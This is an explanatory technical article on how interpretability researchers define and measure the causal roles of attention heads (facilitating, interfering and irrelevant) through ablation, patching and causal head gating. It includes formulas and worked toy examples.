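# Facilitating, interfering and irrelevant attention heads: how causal roles are defined and measured

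## Attention heads, ablation and task performance

An attention head is one of the small parallel units inside a transformer, the neural-network design behind most large language models. Heads move information between the words of a text, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. To learn what one head contributes to a task, researchers switch it off and run the task again. The head is facilitating if performance falls, interfering if it rises, and irrelevant if it stays the same. The result depends on what "switch off" and "performance" mean, and researchers use both terms in several senses.

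### What a head computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, which first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which lets vectors at different positions affect one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

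Each part adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the vector at a position is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

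Head $h$ in layer $\ell$ takes in the vectors of all the tokens, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. It multiplies them by three learned matrices, which gives every token a query, a key and a value:

$$Q_{\ell,h}=XW_Q^{\ell,h},\qquad K_{\ell,h}=XW_K^{\ell,h},\qquad V_{\ell,h}=XW_V^{\ell,h}$$

From these it computes a table of scores $S$, the attention weights $A$ and the output $Z$:

$$S_{\ell,h}=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,Q_{\ell,h}K_{\ell,h}^{\top},\qquad A_{\ell,h}=\mathrm{softmax}(S_{\ell,h}),\qquad Z_{\ell,h}=A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h}$$

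The dot product of one token's query and another token's key scores how well the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with that number. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights that sum to 1. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. The head's output $Z$ at a given token is therefore a weighted average of the values at that token and the tokens before it. When nearly all the weight falls on one earlier token, the head in effect copies that token's value to the current position.

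The $H$ heads of a layer do this side by side. Standard code joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one can cut that matrix into a block for each head and get the same answer as a sum:

$$\mathrm{Output}_\ell=\mathrm{Concat}(Z_{\ell,1},\dots,Z_{\ell,H})\,W_O^{\ell}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}Z_{\ell,h}W_O^{\ell,h}$$

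Because of this equality, a single head can be removed by deleting its term from the sum. This does not change the other heads in the same layer. Later layers keep their weights but receive a different input, so their outputs may change.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as having 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 in total. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers of 128 heads, or more than 16,000 in total. Heads in the Llama models are slightly less separate than in the equation, because groups of them share keys and values. Each layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 8 sets of keys and values for its 24 heads, so three heads share each set. Each head still has its own queries and its own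 block of the output projection, so an experimenter can remove one of the three without changing the other two.

### Measuring performance

Here, a task is a dataset of prompts, each with a target continuation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification, a task that recurs throughout this literature. In a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next token is "Mary".

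Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model gets right. Log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target. For a target $y$ of several tokens after a prompt $x$, the logarithms add up:

$$\log P(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The log-likelihood is 0 for a perfect prediction and more negative for worse ones. Language models learn next-token prediction by minimising the negative log-likelihood. Computing it requires only a text to predict, so it can be used for a long worked solution in mathematics as well as for a single name.

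The two measures can differ on the same model. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, but the indirect object's average probability was only 49%. They mostly tracked a third measure, the logit difference, which is the indirect object's score minus the subject's. It averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the indirect object about 35 times as probable as the subject.

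The choice between accuracy and log-likelihood can change how a head is classified. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right token from 0.9 to 0.6, but that token is still the model's top choice, accuracy stays the same while the log-likelihood drops from −0.11 to −0.51. The head then counts as irrelevant by accuracy but facilitating by log-likelihood. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns of this mismatch for models that already score near the ceiling. Accuracy can also change a lot when log-likelihood barely moves, because a slight shift in probability can flip many answers that were near-ties. Log-likelihood is more sensitive to the effects of single heads, which are often small, though accuracy is closer to what a user of the model would notice.

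### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation means replacing a head's output with something else while the rest of the model runs with its weights unchanged. The ablation effect is the difference this makes:

$$\Delta_h=\mathrm{performance}(\text{model with } h \text{ ablated})-\mathrm{performance}(\text{intact model})$$

If ablating a head lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the effect is −8 percentage points, and the negative sign means that the head was helping. Some papers report positive effects for helpful heads instead. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts in the other order. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) subtracts in the order used here but measures loss, which rises as performance falls.

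Zero ablation, the simplest method, sets the head's output $Z$ to a vector of zeros and needs no further data. The usual objection is that zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and zeroing removes that constant along with the rest of the output. Wang and colleagues suspected this was why zero ablation gave them noisy results.

Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average output over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how this differs from zero ablation by splitting a head's output into its mean and the deviation from that mean on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, whereas mean ablation removes only the deviation. The information that remains therefore depends on the reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because one name occurs twice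 in all of their original sentences and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. They also computed each average within one sentence template, so that the grammar stayed fixed while the names varied.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with the output the same head produced on a different input. The replacement is therefore a value that occurs in the model, while a vector of zeros or an average may not be. However, it can carry false information. For example, a head that copies names would output a name from another sentence. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the head's information about the current input, and spoofing is the harm done by a replacement that misleads later layers. Zero, mean and resample ablation all cause deletion if the replacement is independent of the current input, but they cause different amounts of spoofing, and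 only the damage from deletion measures the head's contribution.

The term "resample" also covers two practices. Li and Janson draw the other input at random from the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a matched prompt that differs in one chosen respect, such as a sentence about Joe Biden instead of Angela Merkel. The matched version is more precise, but it misses heads that do the same thing on both prompts. For example, a head that carries only the information that the answer is a country looks irrelevant, because swapping its outputs changes nothing.

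Ablation results can also be wrong because the code intervenes in the wrong place. A head's output has to be replaced before the output projection, while the heads are still separate. A natural way to write the code is to intervene on the output of the whole attention block, but this zeroes a slice of the mixture of heads that the projection has produced. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared the two versions on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. Their measured effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

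### Gates as partial ablation

Ablation as described so far is all or nothing. A gate makes it a matter of degree. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply each head's output by a number $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, just before the output projection:

$$Z_{\ell,h}=G_{\ell,h}\cdot(A_{\ell,h}V_{\ell,h})$$

A gate of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged. A gate of 0 is equivalent to zero ablation and has the same weakness, which is that later layers also lose the head's average output. A gate of 0.5 halves the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The gate only scales the head's output and doesn't change where the head attends or the information it retrieves. Each head has one gate, so Llama-3.2-3B has 672, and each gate has the same value for every prompt and token.

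Later layers do not respond in proportion to their input, so halving a head's output may have almost no effect or nearly as much effect as removing it. A gate of 0.5 therefore does not mean that a head is half as important. Intermediate values are useful because log-likelihood changes gradually as a gate moves between on and off. This lets an optimiser work out which way to move each gate and adjust them all together, with the model's own weights frozen. Testing every on/off combination of 672 heads would be infeasible.

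### What a head does and whether it helps

Ablations and gates show a head's causal role (its effect on performance in a stated task) but not its functional role (what it computes). The two can differ greatly, as they do in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues found three heads there, which they named name movers. At the end of the sentence, these heads direct most of their attention to the indirect object (average weight 0.59) and copy it towards the output. To check the copying, the researchers passed the vectors of names through each head's value and output matrices and looked at which tokens the result favoured. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This test established the heads' functional role without removing anything.

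When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once by mean ablation, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Judging by this result alone, one would think the name movers were a minor part of the model.

The same circuit contains heads that attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. This makes the right answer less likely on this task, but suppressing names already in the text could help wherever the right continuation is a new name. A head's causal role can therefore change from interfering to facilitating between tasks while its functional role stays the same. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies which heads matter but doesn't explain why they matter or what they compute.

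### From pruning to three roles

Early studies of transformers tried to infer a head's importance from its attention weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this approach lost support in 2019, when researchers showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Removing heads tested their importance more directly. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed single heads from a translation model and found that most removals made no significant difference and a few improved the translations. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used learned gates to prune most of the heads in a model's encoder.

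Researchers at that stage were largely interested in how many heads a model could do without. Counting those heads doesn't separate harmful heads from idle ones, since both are safe to remove. Nam and colleagues distinguished the two in *Causal Head Gating*, which appeared in May 2025 and then at NeurIPS later that year. They gave the facilitating, interfering and irrelevant roles their present names and used fitted gates to give every head a graded score for each role.

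## What the three roles mean

A head is facilitating if the model would do worse on the task without it. Philosophers call this kind of claim a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the pattern as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred", and reports that decades of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of causation along these lines. Interpretability researchers still have good reason to use the pattern, because they can run a language model twice on the same prompt, once with a head and once without it, whereas nobody can rerun history without one event. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, concludes that counterfactual tests are probably still the most usable ones for neural networks, provided that researchers know where they fail.

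### The definition and its six settings

Let $P(S)$ be the model's performance when only the heads in the set $S$ are on. For a head $h$ outside $S$, the ablation effect becomes:

$$\Delta_h(S)=P(S)-P(S\cup\{h\})$$

The set $S$ is the background. In an ordinary single-head ablation it contains every other head in the model. With a margin $\varepsilon\ge 0$, the largest change that still counts as none, the roles are:

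- facilitating if $\Delta_h(S)<-\varepsilon$
- interfering if $\Delta_h(S)>\varepsilon$
- irrelevant if $-\varepsilon\le\Delta_h(S)\le\varepsilon$

$P$ depends on four choices that the notation doesn't show: the model, the task data, the performance measure and the kind of ablation. A head's role also depends on the background and the margin, and changing any one of these six settings can change the role.

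The same type of head can matter a lot in one model and hardly at all in another. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports removing five induction heads from each of several models. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which helps a model predict repeated text. Removing them eliminated 3.6% of that benefit in GPT-2-large and as much as 63.7% in the other models.

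A head's role depends just as much on the task data. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) studies heads that draw a model towards whatever is in its prompt. Switching off these heads, 2% to 4% of the total, raised accuracy on prompts with added context by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of six models. On prompts without added context, the instruction-tuned models lost almost no accuracy. As a group, these heads are therefore interfering when the prompt has added context and close to irrelevant when it doesn't.

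Performance measures can mislead in more ways than the contrast between accuracy and log-likelihood shows. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn about using the logit difference on prompts where the model favours the wrong answer. An ablation that simply damages the model will flatten its predictions and narrow the wrong answer's lead, so the ablated head would seem to have been interfering.

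The kind of ablation determines how much of a component's signal the experimenter removes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the common methods on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal signal on a true-or-false question, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Zero and mean ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts. Two experimenters who both report removing a component may therefore have removed different amounts of its signal.

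Without a margin, hardly any head would count as irrelevant by log-likelihood, because removing almost any head changes it slightly. A margin turns a graded effect into a label, but Mueller notes that the threshold is usually arbitrary. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, use a margin of zero, so a set of heads is beneficial to remove if accuracy on test questions rises at all. One of their removals raised a model's score on a 500-problem programming benchmark from 50.4% to 52.0%, a net gain of eight problems. A margin of two percentage points would make those heads irrelevant. Nguyen and colleagues do guard against a related error by choosing heads on one set of questions and measuring the gain on another, since the best of several hundred heads on any single sample owes part of its effect to luck.

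The remaining setting, the background, causes the most problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind activation patching, the family of methods that includes resample ablation. One is that the intervention does not activate dormant parallel circuits. If it does, the measured effect is due partly to the head and partly to whatever replaced it.

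Even with all six settings stated, a role describes a head's average effect over prompts, so a head that helps on half of them and harms equally on the other half is classified as irrelevant. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that every such claim should name the quantity it estimates and the class of interventions it covers. On their account, an ablation supports a claim about its own effect on the tested prompts, but it does not show that the behaviour has a unique location in the model.

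### Necessary, sufficient, helpful on average, specific

Calling a head necessary is a stronger claim than calling it facilitating. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component eliminates the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. A head whose removal lowers accuracy by a few points is facilitating but not necessary.

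Heimersheim and Nanda match necessity and sufficiency with opposite directions of patching. Noising, a form of resample ablation, tests necessity: the experimenter runs the normal prompt, inserts activations from a matched "corrupted" prompt, and sees what breaks. Denoising tests sufficiency. The experimenter runs the corrupted prompt, inserts activations from the normal one, and sees what recovers. The result of one test doesn't imply the result of the other.

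They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into "Prize". Noising either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary. Denoising the head alone restores nothing, but denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because the inserted value already includes the head's effect. "Sufficient" in the patching sense is thus weaker than it sounds, since the neuron could not produce "Prize" with the rest of the model switched off.

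The stricter test keeps a few heads and removes the others. Bair and colleagues found heads that were close to necessary for a task but far from sufficient. Zeroing as few as five heads could cut performance by up to 60%, but a model that kept such heads and lost most of the others did quite poorly.

A head can also help on average without being either. Bair and colleagues switch off many random subsets of heads, record accuracy each time, and fit a regression with one coefficient per head. Each coefficient estimates how much accuracy changes on average when that head is among those removed. It can be clearly negative even if removing that head alone from the intact model would not lower accuracy.

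To tell whether a head is specific to one task, researchers must also test it on others. Bair and colleagues call a head task-specific if removing it hurts performance substantially on one task but only slightly on unrelated ones. They also found universal heads, whose removal hurts performance on many tasks. A universal head facilitates arithmetic, but calling it an arithmetic head would be misleading.

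Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give sets of heads a separate number for three of these properties. Faithfulness, their measure of sufficiency, is the share of performance that survives when they patch everything outside the set. "Kill", which measures necessity, is the share lost when they patch the set itself. Both are relative to the loss from patching all candidate heads. "Net" measures specificity by subtracting collateral damage:

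$$\mathrm{Net}=\min\{1,\mathrm{Kill}\}-\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}\max\{0,\mathrm{Kill}_j\}$$

Here $\mathcal T$ is the set of other tasks. If patching a set of heads destroys 90% of performance on the target task, 10% on a second task and 30% on a third, its net score is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The $\max$ stops an improvement on one of the other tasks from cancelling out damage to another.

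### When two causes are each enough

Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and that either alone would burn the forest down. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) applies the but-for test that courts use in injury cases, which counts an act as a cause only if the injury would not have occurred without it. By this test, neither the lightning nor the match caused the fire, because the other would have started it anyway.

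There are two ways to handle a fire that either the arsonist's match or the lightning would have started alone. The first is to apply the but-for test under a contingency. If the arsonist had stayed at home, the fire would have depended on the lightning. The second, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), is to treat the lightning and the match together as the cause and each as part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) then assigns each a responsibility of one half. If the fire had needed both, each would have passed the but-for test by itself. For attention heads, the first method means changing the background before testing a head, and the second means removing heads together.

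A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a task. When a later component in the circuit needs both of two heads (an AND relation), removing either one breaks the behaviour, so ablating one head at a time reveals both. When it needs only one of them (an OR relation), ablating one head at a time reveals neither, because the other is enough. Denoising restores heads instead of removing them. Restoring one head recovers the behaviour in an OR relation but not in an AND relation, so denoising one head at a time misses the AND heads.

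Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used this asymmetry to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 small. They searched for the indirect-object circuit by both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did, meaning that the contributions sum. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, and for ADDER it did much more. For OR, removing one did little, but this result is partly built into the method, because a connection was labelled OR only if the noising search had missed it. A more informative finding is that OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND connections typically joined different functions.

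Redundancy can be approximate rather than an exact OR. Mueller describes two neurons that each push a third close to the top of an S-shaped response curve. The third is barely more active with both than with one, so removing either changes little. In 2024, Mueller found no demonstrated case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected the effects of most parallel causes to add up, in which case each cause would have a measurable effect.

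Later results in vision-language models fit that expectation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B that push the model toward an answer remembered from training over what a picture shows. Of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were turned off, 85.5% did not change no matter which single head was turned off. Yet removing single heads reduced the remembered answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The heads' contributions were roughly additive, but counting only changed answers made them look redundant.

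Backup heads, such as those for the name movers in GPT-2 small, take over only after another head fails. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the three name movers together with eight known backups, and the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Testing every combination would catch such cases, but the heads of Llama-3.2-3B already form 225,456 pairs and about 50 million triples.

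### An example with four heads

A made-up model with four heads, A, B, C and E, shows how these problems combine. Its score on a task follows three rules:

- It gains 10 points if A or B is on (having both adds nothing).
- It loses 4 points if E is on while C is off.
- It loses 1 point if C is on.

With all four heads on, the score is 10 − 1 = 9.

| Heads removed | Score | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
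| none | 9 | – |
| A | 9 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 0 |
| C | 6 | −3 |
| A and B | −1 | −10 |
| C and E | 10 | +1 |

Heads A and B supply the whole score between them. As in the forest fire example, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing heads one at a time wrongly suggests that only C matters.

E looks irrelevant for another reason: C completely cancels the harm it does. C itself lowers performance by 1 point but prevents a 4-point loss when E is present, so removing C from the intact model makes performance worse. Once E is gone, removing C gains a point. C is therefore facilitating when E is present and interfering when E is absent, although its own computation is the same in both cases.

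### Which background should define the role?

Researchers can define a head's role in the intact model, in the reduced model that performs best, or as an average over many backgrounds. In the example, the best reduced models score 10, and they all leave out C and E and keep A, B or both. The averages below give each of the other heads an even chance of being on.

| Head | Intact model | Best reduced model | Average |
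|---|---|---|---|
| A | irrelevant (0) | facilitating (−10) if B is off, otherwise irrelevant (0) | facilitating (−5) |
| B | irrelevant (0) | facilitating (−10) if A is off, otherwise irrelevant (0) | facilitating (−5) |
| C | facilitating (−3) | interfering (+1) | facilitating (−1) |
| E | irrelevant (0) | interfering (+4) | interfering (+2) |

Testing heads in the intact model makes sense because that is the model people use. Someone who wants to know what will happen if they delete only C needs the −3. The test is also easy to repeat and takes little compute, with one evaluation per head plus one for the baseline. Its weakness is that the column of zeros can include both backups and heads that do nothing. Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly dormant backup and a head that does nothing can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects, so no score built from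 those three measurements can distinguish them, however precise the measurements are.

Testing heads in a reduced model reveals ones like E, whose harm another head masks in the intact model. It also shows which heads to keep in a model meant only for this task. Nam and colleagues use a similar definition, because they test heads in a model whose other gates they have already fitted to the task. But C's label from the reduced model could mislead anyone who applied it to the intact model, where removing C but keeping E lowers performance by 3 points.

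The best reduced model may also not be unique. In this example three models tie, and A's role depends on which one the search finds. A search that favours keeping heads finds the model with both A and B, while one that favours dropping them finds a model with only one of the two. Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several circuits can reproduce a behaviour without error, and the number of valid explanations grows substantially with model size.

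Asking for the smallest circuit would help only if researchers agreed on what "smallest" means. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates four notions of a minimal circuit, using a toy network in which two components carry the same signal and cancel each other. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it because nothing cancels the other. Testing each component by removing it on its own would therefore make both look necessary when the network needs neither, the reverse of what happens with A and B.

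Averaging over backgrounds avoids having to pick one. It credits A and B for the work that either can do and marks E as harmful. Bair and colleagues' regression estimates such an average from random removals, and Shapley values weight the backgrounds differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over sets of heads patched together, while holding some later components at their normal values so they cannot compensate. In GPT-2 small, this ranked the name movers above their backups, with losses of 1.16 and 0.60 in the logit difference. Patching each group alone had given losses of 0.14 and 0.74. The large effect of patching the backups alone is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are dormant in the intact model. The effect may arise because patching feeds them names from another prompt instead of silencing them.

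The drawback of an average is that it depends on which backgrounds go into it, and many of those are damaged models that nobody would run. It can also conceal a change of sign. C's average of −1 is the midpoint between −3 with E on and +1 with E off. If each of the other heads is on with probability $p$, C's average effect is

$$-3p+1\cdot(1-p)=1-4p$$

C is therefore facilitating on average when more than a quarter of the other heads tend to be on, interfering when fewer are, and irrelevant at exactly one quarter.

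## How two sets of gates become three role scores

Causal head gating searches for a reduced model in which to test heads. It uses gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, to adjust all the gates slightly at each step to lower a loss. Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, once with a mild pressure to keep heads and once with a mild pressure to remove them. They infer a head's role from how its gate responds to each pressure.

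### The loss

With the model's own weights frozen, the only adjustable numbers are the gate logits $g_{\ell,h}$, one per head, which have nothing to do with the logits that the model assigns to tokens. A gate logit can take any value, and the sigmoid function turns it into a gate between 0 and 1:

$$G_{\ell,h}=\sigma(g_{\ell,h})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g_{\ell,h}}}$$

A logit of 0 gives a gate of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.982, and a logit of −4 gives 0.018. The gate multiplies the head's output just before the output projection, and the optimiser minimises

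$$\mathcal L(G;\lambda)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\mathrm{clip}(g_{\ell,h})$$

The first term is the negative log-likelihood of each target $y$ given its prompt $x$, with the gates in place. It counts only the target's tokens, which the user marks in the method's code package, *Causal Head Gating (CHG)* on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. For a copying task, the user marks only the last token, and for a generation task, the whole target text. Solved examples in the prompt don't count. A head that helps the model predict the prompt but not the target therefore does not reduce this term.

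The second term adds up the gate logits and multiplies the total by λ. When λ is positive, higher logits lower the loss, so the term pushes gates towards 1, while a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues call this L1 regularisation, which usually penalises absolute values. Here the logits keep their signs, so changing the sign of λ reverses the direction of the push.

Without clipping, the optimiser could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by driving the logits of idle heads towards minus infinity. Clipping the logits prevents this because the second term stops changing once a logit passes the bound. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method to study why models answer questions they should decline, clips the logits at −4 and 4 and attributes this bound to Nam and colleagues. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues,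 2026) uses the same bound.

As long as a logit is within the bound, the upward push on it at each update is proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial g}=b\,G(1-G)+\lambda$$

Here $b$ is the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as the gate opens, with the other gates held at their current values. It is positive if the head is helping and negative if it is doing harm. The factor $G(1-G)$, which comes from the sigmoid, peaks at 0.25 when the gate is half open and shrinks to about 0.018 when the logit reaches 4 or −4. The task therefore influences a gate less as the gate nears 0 or 1, while the pressure from λ stays the same.

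### Why a single fit is ambiguous

With λ at 0, only the task moves the gates. A helpful head's gate rises towards 1 and a harmful head's gate falls towards 0. For an irrelevant head, $b$ is close to 0, so its gate stays roughly where it started. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues start the gates at random values between 0.02 and 0.98. If an irrelevant head's gate starts at 0.95, it will end near 0.95, where a helpful head's gate might also end. Nam and colleagues call a high gate "causal" if the head is helpful and "incidental" if it is irrelevant, but you can't tell which it is from the value alone. A gate near 0 is also ambiguous, because it may belong to a harmful head or to an irrelevant one whose gate started low.

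Pushing the gates in one direction resolves half of the ambiguity. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes one such method, which learns a single set of on/off gates for a frozen model. All heads start on, with $\sigma(g)$ at about 0.99, and the objective favours turning heads off unless the loss rises by more than a permitted amount. The task needs the heads that stay on, but those that go off can be either idle or harmful, as in the pruning studies of 2019.

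A single fit that favors keeping heads would have the opposite weakness. It would identify the harmful heads, whose gates would stay shut, but it could not separate needed heads from idle ones, because both would have open gates.

### Two fits from a shared start

Nam and colleagues therefore use both pressures, in three stages:

1. Fit the gates with λ = 0.
2. Copy the result and continue fitting with λ > 0. This gives the retention gates, $G^+$.
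3. Go back to the result of stage 1 and continue fitting with λ < 0. This gives the removal gates, $G^-$.

A helpful head's gate stays near 1 in both later fits because the task's upward push on it is stronger than the removal pressure. A harmful head's gate stays near 0 in both. The task doesn't push an irrelevant head's gate in either direction, so the gate goes to 1 in one fit and to 0 in the other.

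The two fits share a starting point so that their gates can be compared. If either of two heads can do a job, fits from separate random starts might keep different heads. A head could then have a high gate in one fit and a low gate in the other because of the different starts, regardless of the pressure on the gates.

The package's example fits ten sets of gates, with 500 updates before the pressure starts and 500 under it, using a pressure weight of 0.15. According to the README, positive pressure pushes gates towards 0, the reverse of the equation above, so comparing results requires checking which way the gates were pushed, not just the sign of λ.

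Nguyen, Xu and colleagues use 100 updates per stage, on batches of 16 prompts. Their optimiser, Adam, scales each gate's step according to its recent gradients, so a gate with a small but consistent gradient still moves at close to the chosen step size. In the two later stages, that step size starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1. If the task gradient doesn't counteract the change, a gate's logit could go from 4 to −4 in fewer than 20 updates, so 100 should be plenty.

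With fewer than 50 examples, Ren and colleagues fitted the gates in an average of 39 seconds for Mistral-7B and 88 seconds for Gemma-2-9B, not counting the time to load the model.

### The three scores

Nam and colleagues turn each head's two gates into three scores:

$$\text{facilitation}=G^-,\qquad \text{interference}=1-G^+,\qquad \text{irrelevance}=G^+(1-G^-)$$

Facilitation is high when a gate stays open despite pressure to close, and interference is high when a gate stays shut despite pressure to open. Irrelevance is high only when the gate closes under pressure to close and opens under pressure to open. The invented numbers below show one clear case of each.

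| Head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation | Interference | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Q | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| R | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

P is facilitating, Q is interfering and R is irrelevant. P and R would look the same in the retention fit alone (0.98 and 0.97), and Q and R would look the same in the removal fit alone (0.02 and 0.03). Nam and colleagues count a head as having a role if its score for that role is at least 0.5.

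Real gates are often as clearly high or low as these. Across the ten models that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied, 80% of the retention gates and 78% of the removal gates were below 0.1 or above 0.9. These figures include gates on feed-forward layers as well as heads. They fitted gates for only 72 to 87 components per model, which they had chosen beforehand as likely to matter.

The PyPI page calls heads with high removal gates "necessary" and heads with high retention gates "sufficient". Both words are too strong. A high removal gate means that the head was needed for the task in one fitted model, where the optimiser may already have shut off another head that could have replaced it. A high retention gate doesn't mean that the head could do the task alone, and irrelevant heads also have high retention gates. The page also swaps the patterns for interfering and irrelevant heads, as Ren and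 colleagues do in their later paper.

The meaning of the scores also depends on the first term of the loss. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with a margin, the score of the model's most likely way to begin an answer minus the score of its most likely way to begin declining. Their loss rewards a high margin on questions that have an answer and a low one on questions that don't. In their example, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes the model towards answering in both cases, but the optimiser closes its gate because the push is stronger where the model should decline. They label such a component "abstention-promoting". In the terms used here it is interfering, because it hinders the task of telling the two kinds of question apart. Contrastive gating, a variant from Nam and colleagues, changes the loss to reward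 success on one dataset and failure on another.

### A misprinted formula and a fourth pattern

The formula for irrelevance given above comes from Nam and colleagues' table of roles. The paper's text swaps the two sets of gates, giving $G^-(1-G^+)$. The table must be right, because for head R, whose gate follows the pressure in both directions, the table's formula gives 0.94 and the text's gives 0.0009. Anyone who used the text's formula would find hardly any irrelevant heads.

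The misprinted expression does measure something, as adding the three scores shows:

$$G^-+(1-G^+)+G^+(1-G^-)=1+G^-(1-G^+)$$

The scores are therefore not shares of a whole, and for heads like P, Q and R they add up to slightly more than 1. The excess equals the expression in the text, and is large only when a gate is low under retention pressure and high under removal pressure. For example, a head with $G^+=0.10$ and $G^-=0.90$ has facilitation and interference scores of 0.90 each and an irrelevance score of 0.01, for a sum of 1.81. By the 0.5 rule, this head is both facilitating and interfering.

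Apart from noise in the fitting, only changes in the other gates can make a gate close under retention, which pushes it open, and open under removal, which pushes it closed. If the other gates stayed fixed, the retention gate could never end up below the removal gate, because both fits start from the same value and, at any given value, the upward push is stronger under retention.

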